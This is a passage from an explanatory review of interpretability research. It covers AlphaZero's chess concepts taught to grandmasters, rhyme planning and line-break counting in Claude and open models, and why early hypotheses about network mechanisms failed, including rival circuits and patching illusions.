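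A weak student might improve after studying any good moves, so the researchers trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy that studied prototypes learned more. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But the prototype-trained copy also improved more on random positions than the copy trained on them, so the prototypes may be good training material in general as well as teaching a particular concept. Filtering the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught removed 97.6 per cent of them.

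The novelty filter asks whether a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions of each set. They then rebuilt v as closely as possible from k directions of each kind and calculated

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Together, the filters left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

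The novelty score is biased because the researchers found the directions in positions from AlphaZero's own games. Those games would probably fit the directions somewhat better than human games would, even if people knew the ideas well.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then gave the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the players studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the repeats in the second phase.

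An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "something new". They also found the positions very complicated, and said one idea was hard to spot even after they had seen the solution. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, includes comments in which players disagree with AlphaZero's choice.

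### A bishop that takes two moves instead of one

In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the grandmaster's choice.

AlphaZero, playing White, has in effect given Black a free move, but the move weakens the squares around Black's king. A few moves later, White lets Black take the queen and gets only a knight and a bishop for it. By the usual count, White gives up 9 points for 6. It has no immediate attack and continues to develop pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there.

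Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2 and, several moves later, sacrifices a pawn on b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too. Commenting on AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan to push the b-pawn "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They drew a graph of how the new concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links are compatible with both puzzles, but also with many ordinary plans.

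### Did the players learn the concepts?

The scores rose by an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Because scores can only change by whole puzzles, the smallest standard error that fits these counts and this average is about 0.32, which puts the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The increase could still be statistically significant, but this calculation treats the concepts as independent, and they may not be, because each player contributed three or four of them.

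A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student networks were compared with a copy trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before the final test. The players may have improved because they got used to the format or because the new puzzles were easier. They may also have learned what kind of answer AlphaZero tends to give. In all three positions shown in the main text, the solution is a quiet move where many players would expect something more direct or natural. A player who noticed this could do better on the puzzles for every concept without learning any of the concepts.

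Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players of this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are therefore less likely than weaker players to be influenced in this way, though they say the size of the effect is unclear. Their argument is reasonable for the players' skill at finding unusual moves. It is less convincing for the scoring, which rewards agreement with AlphaZero, because even a world champion has to learn which moves a particular engine tends to choose. Testing each player on another player's concepts as well as their own would have helped to separate concept learning from more general learning, since only concept learning should improve results more on the concepts a player had studied.

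Schut and colleagues gave each player different concepts because they couldn't know in advance which ones people would be able to learn, and because the players had little time. They present the result as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger study. In a summary on the website of an Oxford research group, they also call the human study preliminary. They make a stronger claim in the abstract of the published paper, where they say that such discovery and teaching is possible "at the highest human level".

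### New ideas or unusual uses of old ones?

The ideas in the bishop puzzle are all familiar to chess players, who have long provoked pawn weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines these ideas and where it applies them. They define superhuman knowledge to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as well as knowledge that people lack altogether. They also argue that any description in words will make a new concept sound like an old one, because words refer to ideas people already have.

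That argument makes the claim difficult to test, because any concept people can describe resembles what they already know, and nobody can check what the others are. The novelty score doesn't resolve this, because it measures what occurs in games. Grandmasters may know an idea and avoid it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate at the board. Schut and colleagues note that people choose moves partly to exploit an opponent's limited time or energy, whereas AlphaZero trains to play the best move. The set of ideas people have also changes, since players have studied AlphaZero's published games and may have adopted some of its ideas.

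The evidence therefore suggests that AlphaZero finds strong plans that the world's best players tend to overlook, and that the method can collect examples of them automatically. The players scored low before studying, which supports the first claim, although the researchers had selected positions that even a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong. Whether each group of positions illustrates one new idea is much less certain.

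It is also uncertain how commonly other networks would learn such ideas. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the resulting networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred a different one. Schut and colleagues did not report whether a newly trained AlphaZero would learn the same concepts.

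### What a concept vector explains

Even a new concept would be a variable, not an algorithm. Like a probe, a concept vector doesn't show how the network computes the variable or whether later layers use it. The teaching experiments show that the positions a vector selects are instructive, but they don't answer either question, since the positions could be instructive even if AlphaZero didn't use the vector.

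Removing this concept's direction from AlphaZero's activations would be a more informative test. If AlphaZero chooses the bishop move because of the concept, the move should become less likely, and play in unrelated positions should stay mostly unchanged. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues tested the effect of amplifying concept vectors, but only for themes that people had already labelled, not for the new concepts.

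Part of the idea may also be in the lines that AlphaZero's search explores rather than in the network. The inequalities compare positions from the search tree, so a direction that satisfies them could reflect only that one line turns out better than another. Researchers studying Leela have traced information about future moves inside the network, but nobody has done the same for these concepts.

Other researchers would find it hard to check these findings on AlphaZero. DeepMind has not released the code or the games, and Schut and colleagues published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. No larger or controlled version of the grandmaster study appears to have followed by October 2026. Leela's network is open, so researchers could apply the method there and add the missing interventions.

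## How do language models choose a rhyme and a line break?

A language model writing a rhyming couplet faces a small version of the look-ahead problem in chess, because the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "starving".

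Anthropic reports that its researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan rhyming lines. They expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, with one path through the network favouring words that make sense and another favouring words that rhyme. They published this expectation together with the result that contradicted it, so the expectation is less well documented than the published claim that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

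### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues used the method they had applied to addition to trace how Claude produced the word "rabbit". Important parts of the circuit were at the newline token between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped raise the logit of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

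When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They tried the same change at each token of the prompt and the line, and it affected the last word only when they made it at the newline.

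To test whether Claude's early choice of rhyme affects the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to wording that leads to "habit". The researchers also let Claude rewrite the whole line 500 times under each intervention, and the sentence structure changed to suit the new ending.

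Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The published successes include a line that ends in "hare", so this figure may be slightly too high. The test shows that Claude can write towards an inserted target, but it doesn't measure how often Claude sets one itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their replacement network may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned.

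### Looking for plans in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for similar planning in open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it encoded a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. No feature met these criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only just before that word, where cues from the sound and from "had to" combined. This is close to the improvisation that Anthropic had expected in Claude. The same model did meet the criteria in some programming tasks.

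In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and planning looked much more common. To steer a model towards a new rhyme, they took its average activation at the end of first lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for the old rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. After a line that ended in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they shifted the activation towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

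A new rhyme is weak evidence of planning if the edit is at the last word of the first line. The edit changes the sound that the next line has to match, so a model that improvises would also end on the new sound. Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words between the two rhyming words. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that last word again. Even with no first line to rhyme with, every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written with the edit in place led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unedited lines led to the original.

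The wording therefore leads towards the rhyme, but perhaps only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme affected the model's predictions mainly near the end of the line. A model that ended its line as soon as a rhyming word fitted might also pass the test.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reach a more negative conclusion about rhymes in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it (backward planning). The largest model does this over short distances. For example, it continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", and switching off its features for "accountant" makes "an" less likely.

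The larger Qwen models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match. Changing the features for this sound made the model rhyme with a different sound about 40 per cent of the time, while it normally rhymes correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The intervention also changed earlier words in the line, but the changed words did not suit the new rhyme any better. With the intervention still active, the model reached the new rhyme just as often when it continued from the original wording.

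The disagreement may come partly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could suggest an ending. Hanna and Ameisen kept the signal for the rhyme, which could outweigh any effect of the wording. They also found a few features that seem to prepare short phrases, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Both sets of results would fit models that adjust the last few words to the rhyme but don't plan the whole line.

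### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked in three families of open models for a plan at the newline, where Claude's had been found. In many of the larger models, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui copied in activations from a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when the activations were copied at every layer.

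| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only the largest Gemma used the rhyme information at the newline. Patching the last word changed the rhyme until around layer 30, after which patching the newline did. Five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the newline accounted for about 90 per cent of the newline's effect. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the newline in this model and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain the difference between models, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed almost no effect.

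The low figures at the newline show that a successful probe there is poor evidence of a plan. The other models may still plan, since a model could attend to the last word of the first line each time it writes a word and still choose its words to suit the rhyme.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the injection experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. A word injected at the newline became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

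In these models, injecting a rhyme word had a clear effect only at or next to the last token before the rhyme. Random features usually had their greatest effect there too, so an effect confined to one position doesn't by itself indicate planning. The result for Claude is more informative because the newline comes several words before the rhyme. Jacopin regards the negative findings as limiting how widely the Claude result applies, not as refuting it. The models are much smaller than Claude, and Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line.

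### Counting characters

To break lines in text of a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings, a model must predict the next word and also know whether it will fit. The model receives tokens, and its input doesn't include how many characters each one contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with its space and full stop. Only 8 are left, so the model starts a new line.

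The simplest mechanism would store the character count as a single number, along one direction in the residual stream, and subtract it from the line width. Gurnee and colleagues began by training probes for a single number. They didn't know to separate the current count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at newline tokens. They made little progress until they examined the model's sparse features. Line breaking is a weaker case of an unanticipated algorithm than rhyming because they recorded how they first searched but made no explicit prediction.

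The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, with wider ranges for higher counts. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation between these averages, which lay along a twisting curve that partly resembles the helix for numbers in addition. The results of a linear probe could easily have been taken as confirmation of a number line, because the probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count after layer 1.

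A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without needing very large activations for long lines. It also makes the count easier to compare with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the count i and the width k each lay on a line, the result would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak when i approaches k. A circle is a simplified version of the curve that shows how the comparison can work. If i is at angle ωi and k at angle ωk, a head can rotate the first by ωε and obtain

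cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. With ω = 2.4°, so that 150 characters make a full turn, and ε = 8, the score for a 50-character line is 0.31 after 12 characters and 1 after 42. After 41 characters it is 0.999, so one circle barely separates neighbouring counts. The extra dimensions of Claude's curve make the distinction sharper.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the length of the current line with the line width. Each attends to the previous newline, where the line width is represented, when the current line is nearly full. The heads use different offsets because one head's output alone is ambiguous. For example, one head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but the sum of three heads' outputs distinguished all the remaining-character counts.

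Claude then has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. Its late layers represent these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to the average activations distinguished real line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

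Like Othello-GPT, Claude adds up partial results rather than keeping a running tally, and it gets the character count from many rough estimates. Heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. They estimate the count from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct it if the tokens are unusually long or short. A head that attends to the newline for eight tokens would start from an estimate of about 32 characters. Five heads in the first layer explained 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads across two layers explained 97 per cent.

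### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its main directions from an early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example with

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation for 42 characters and μ_c is the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens, in three early layers, and adjusted the earlier token's count to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. Similar edits to the number of characters remaining also worked.

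Their account of the counting heads led to another test, which used only ordinary text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to @@, which appears in records of code changes. Inserting @@ in the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols. Insertions that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to affect the prediction more.

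Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. The follow-up paper *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well an open model predicts line breaks.

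## Why were the first hypotheses wrong, and what exposed them?

The table compares what researchers first expected in each case with what they later found. It leaves out AlphaZero's chess concepts because nobody had published a hypothesis about how the network computes them.

| Case | First hypothesis | Later finding | What exposed the error | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's board | Non-linear record of black and white discs | Linear record of own and opponent's discs | Neurons that switched colour every move, then probes with new labels | Labels settled; how the network computes the board is open |
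| Modular addition | Small transformers use the Clock | Some average the two points (Pizza) | Gradients and logits that did not fit the Clock | Well supported for constant attention |
| Clock and Pizza | Two separate algorithms | Both example networks begin with a disc of midpoints | Re-analysis of released models | Disputed; nobody has intervened on the disc |
| Permutations | Neurons multiply matrices | Neurons are constant on cosets | Plots of single neurons' inputs | A joint account covers about half the networks |
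| Modular multiplication | No compact pattern | A few waves in the discrete logarithm | Sorting the numbers by logarithm | Representation well supported; later steps untested |
| Two-digit sums in open models | Number line or separate digits | A line combined with circles (helix) | Fourier analysis, then patching | Helix well supported; method of adding disputed |
| 36 + 59 in Claude | School method or memorised sums | Rough size plus exact last digit | Tracing and suppressing features | One model, incomplete diagram |
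| Months in Llama | Counting around a circle of twelve | Ordinary sum, then conversion to a month | Exchanging sums between tasks | Strong for one model; conversion unexplained |
| Leela's chess moves | Pattern recognition considered possible | Use of information about future moves | Patching the squares of those moves | Look-ahead supported; its form unknown |
| Rhymes in Claude | Rhyme chosen at the end of the line | Rhyme word active before the line begins | Suppressing and injecting the word | Seen in about half the poems; mixed results in open models |
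| Line breaks in Claude | Character count stored as one number | Count stored along a curve | Sparse features, after probes led nowhere | One model; some steps unexplained |

### Where the guesses came from

Researchers often name variables from their own point of view. They labelled Othello discs black and white, as a spectator would, and when they looked for waves in a network that multiplies, they listed the numbers in counting order. Better variables were already available in the mathematics of both tasks. The rules of Othello define a legal move by the player's own discs and the opponent's, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Researchers might have avoided both mistakes by writing each task's rules in several equivalent forms and probing for the variables in each.

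Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in general terms in *Position*, a call for more research on how training shapes models. They ask which structures in a network's activations only reflect patterns in the input data, which reveal how the network processes that data, and which come from the researchers' own minds. However, a human point of view can't explain every error in the table. The network that used the Pizza algorithm had the circles researchers expected, but they were wrong about how it combined two points.

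Other guesses came from textbooks or from smaller networks. Schools teach column addition. The circle of twelve months and the matrices for permutations both extend the Clock, which researchers had found in small transformers trained only on modular addition. These guesses were often right about the algorithm's components. Llama does add on circles, for example, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. Those periods don't help a network trained only on sums modulo 113, but decimal numbers appear throughout a language model's training text. Rhyming is an exception to this explanation, because people who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, so Anthropic's researchers would have guessed correctly if they had borrowed the human method.

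Their guess fits another explanation, that people doubt a network can plan when it produces one word or move at a time. Little else in the table supports this explanation. Jenner and colleagues thought it plausible that Leela relied on patterns, but also that it looked ahead. The doubt was also reasonable, because some small open models do seem to improvise their rhymes. Asking what a network can compute in a single pass can also lead to a correct conclusion, as when researchers ruled out that Othello-GPT replays the game move by move.

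### Why wrong guesses looked right

Researchers can easily mistake a striking shape in a network's activations for a computation. Circular embeddings suggested the Clock algorithm in a network that turned out to use the Pizza algorithm, and months arranged in a circle in language models' activations suggested that the models count around it. The argument that the Clock and the Pizza are the same may involve the same error, since a disc of midpoints doesn't show what later layers do with them.

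*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs. The paper lists four ways in which explanations of networks go wrong. One is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another, such as taking a probe's success as evidence that the network computes what the probe detects. In the paper's demonstration, a probe had some success at distinguishing positive film reviews from negative ones even though the language model's weights were random.

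The shape of a model's internal representations can also lead researchers to the right answer, as the curve for Claude's character count did. Gurnee and colleagues explained the steps that use the curve, which the early work on calendar circles had not done for the circles.

Researchers have also assumed a single mechanism where several contribute. Claude uses two paths to add 36 and 59, and Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way of choosing legal moves late in the game. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models normally work this way, producing outputs through many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. They cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital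 to produce "Austin". Claude also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which a researcher who tested only for the two-step route could easily miss.

Researchers had expected Llama to use a separate circle for each calendar cycle, but Feucht and colleagues found that months, weekdays and hours share one small set of neurons. Queloz and Beckmann point out that even this shared mechanism has several parts, because each circle leaves several possible answers, which the others narrow down.

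Wrong hypotheses most often survived because they had passed tests that their rivals would also have passed. The trace formula also fits networks that count shared cosets, the Clock formula fitted a Pizza network fairly well, and Li and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT's board worked despite the wrong labels. The rhyming case is different because the researchers' expectation had not passed any published test before the researchers themselves contradicted it.

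### What exposed the errors

Most of the corrections began with an observation that did not fit the first hypothesis. Zhong and colleagues noticed that two gradients were almost identical, although they should have differed if the network used the Clock algorithm. Stander and colleagues plotted the input to one neuron and saw only a few distinct values. Such anomalies take little work to find, but they don't reveal what is wrong, and researchers may not recognise them as anomalies. When linear probes failed on Othello-GPT and non-linear ones succeeded, Li and colleagues took this as a discovery about the network, while Nanda suspected a simpler explanation.

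New labels produced the largest improvements. For example, sorting the numbers by logarithm made nearly all the neurons in the multiplying network periodic. But a result like this shows only which variables the network represents, not the steps between them.

When a team released its network's weights, other researchers could check its conclusions on the same network. Nanda found the better labels for Othello-GPT in the model that Li and colleagues had trained, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined Zhong and colleagues' two example models. Stander and colleagues had to train new networks to challenge the matrix account. Outside researchers cannot use either method to check the findings on Claude or AlphaZero.

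The best evidence comes from interventions for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. When Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions into plain additions, the model gave different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, which a circle of twelve could not have produced. In the rhyming experiment, the model responded to a word injected several words before the end of the line, although a model that improvised would not be expected to respond.

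Checking that rival hypotheses make different predictions takes care. Stander and colleagues' test with absolute values seemed to favour the coset hypothesis over the matrix hypothesis, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later got a similar result on a network that the coset hypothesis could not fit.

An explanation can also be tested against a network's mistakes, because a correct one should predict where the network fails. Biderman and colleagues want explanations to predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour. They recommend testing these predictions on unfamiliar inputs where the proposed mechanism would still work but competing shortcuts would fail.

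The Pizza algorithm meets part of this standard because it correctly predicts trouble with pairs of opposite numbers. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaking also meets part of it, since it led them to text that disrupts line breaking. When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, it is often off by exactly 10, but this error is less useful as evidence because it fits more than one account of addition.

Comparisons with randomised networks would have exposed few of these errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results, but calls this a low bar and also asks for tests against explicit rival hypotheses. In the Othello-GPT work, for example, Li and colleagues' probes did far better on the trained network than on an untrained one, even though their labels were wrong.

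### Exploration and planned tests

Anyone who looks through thousands of neurons will find some patterns by chance, so patterns found through exploration need to be tested afterward. Nanda's work on Othello-GPT began as a weekend of exploration, and the line-breaking study changed course after its first probes revealed little. The coset account seems to have started with a plot that nobody had planned as a test. In each case, the researchers followed up with experiments that could have failed, such as Nanda and colleagues' systematic edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

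Anthropic designed its rhyming experiment to support a view, but the results refuted it. The studies of months and chess were also built around predictions. Feucht and colleagues worked out which answer each patch should produce, and Jenner and colleagues guessed in advance that Leela would store information about a future move on the squares involved. In the Pizza study, Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input, then worked out the new algorithm from the anomalies they found.

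### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A hypothesis that passes every available test may have rivals that would also pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted such rivals in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different combinations of logic gates can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and returns 1 if either is true.

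The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

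One search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. By the field's own criteria, the network therefore runs both algorithms.

In further experiments with other logic gates, Méloux and colleagues found far more explanations for larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

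These counts overstate how many different algorithms there are, because Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A two-input gate also has only four cases to get right, so different explanations can easily fit all of them, whereas modular addition with n = 113 has 12,769 cases. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so a model trained on many tasks might also have fewer.

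The problem persisted in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why.

The researchers also consider whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network. On a pragmatic view, all of them are acceptable if each predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves open which algorithm the network uses. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The researchers suggest requiring each explanation to include a justification for the parts of the network it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal tests as necessary but insufficient,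 and adds that an all-or-nothing standard makes partial explanations hard to assess.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers have looked for the same problem in language models, mostly with a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" and has to continue with "Mary".

Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the names task even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the simplicity of the map may be better evidence than the score that a network uses the algorithm.

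Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the names task with everything else switched off. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500, and both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Over 20 searches, the number of connections common to all the sets kept shrinking. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers shouldn't call it the mechanism for the task.

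The measurements leave some doubt about how independent the two sets are. When all the connections in either set were removed, the model chose the right name in only about 46 per cent of cases, even though more than nine tenths of the other set remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or each set works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In the second case, the search may have assembled circuits that the intact model doesn't rely on.

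*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports the idea of a shared core. It examines how five Pythia models of different sizes copy sequences, and extracts a separate circuit for each of four input frequency bands. The circuits differed in structure, but connections specific to one band worked with 81 to 97 per cent efficiency on the others. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three bands recovered 99 per cent or more of the full circuit's accuracy.

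The results come from different tasks and different search methods, as Chen and colleagues rewarded theirs for finding circuits with little in common. Together, they suggest that a difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence of two algorithms. Before concluding that the algorithms differ, a researcher has to check whether each circuit works in the other's place and what the circuits share.

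### A patch that creates a signal

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching a direction in a network's activations can mislead researchers. The patch can make the network behave as if that direction held a variable, even if the network normally carries that variable elsewhere.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

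0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs, so only the third passes the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations for 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output because it turns variation in the first unit into activity in the second, which makes the direction appear to hold the input.

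Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the names task. Earlier researchers had identified attention heads that signal whether the repeated name comes first or second, and later heads that use this signal to pick the other name. An MLP between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

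The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
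| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, but replacing the whole MLP did not have the expected effect. Most of the single direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that can't influence the output, as would happen in the copying network. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect after the same removal, so they regard it as a faithful representation of the signal.

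Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They show that the test for illusions also rejects the third unit of the copying network, which both sides agree carries the number. Part of that unit's direction has no effect on the output if the second unit changes to cancel it. Without this part, the patch from 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They see such effects as facts about how networks represent information, not as illusions.

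Wu and colleagues also dismiss the result for the MLP. They argue that a patch that changes only 4.2 per cent of answers is not a finding, and that interchange accuracy was around 85 per cent in their own work on the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

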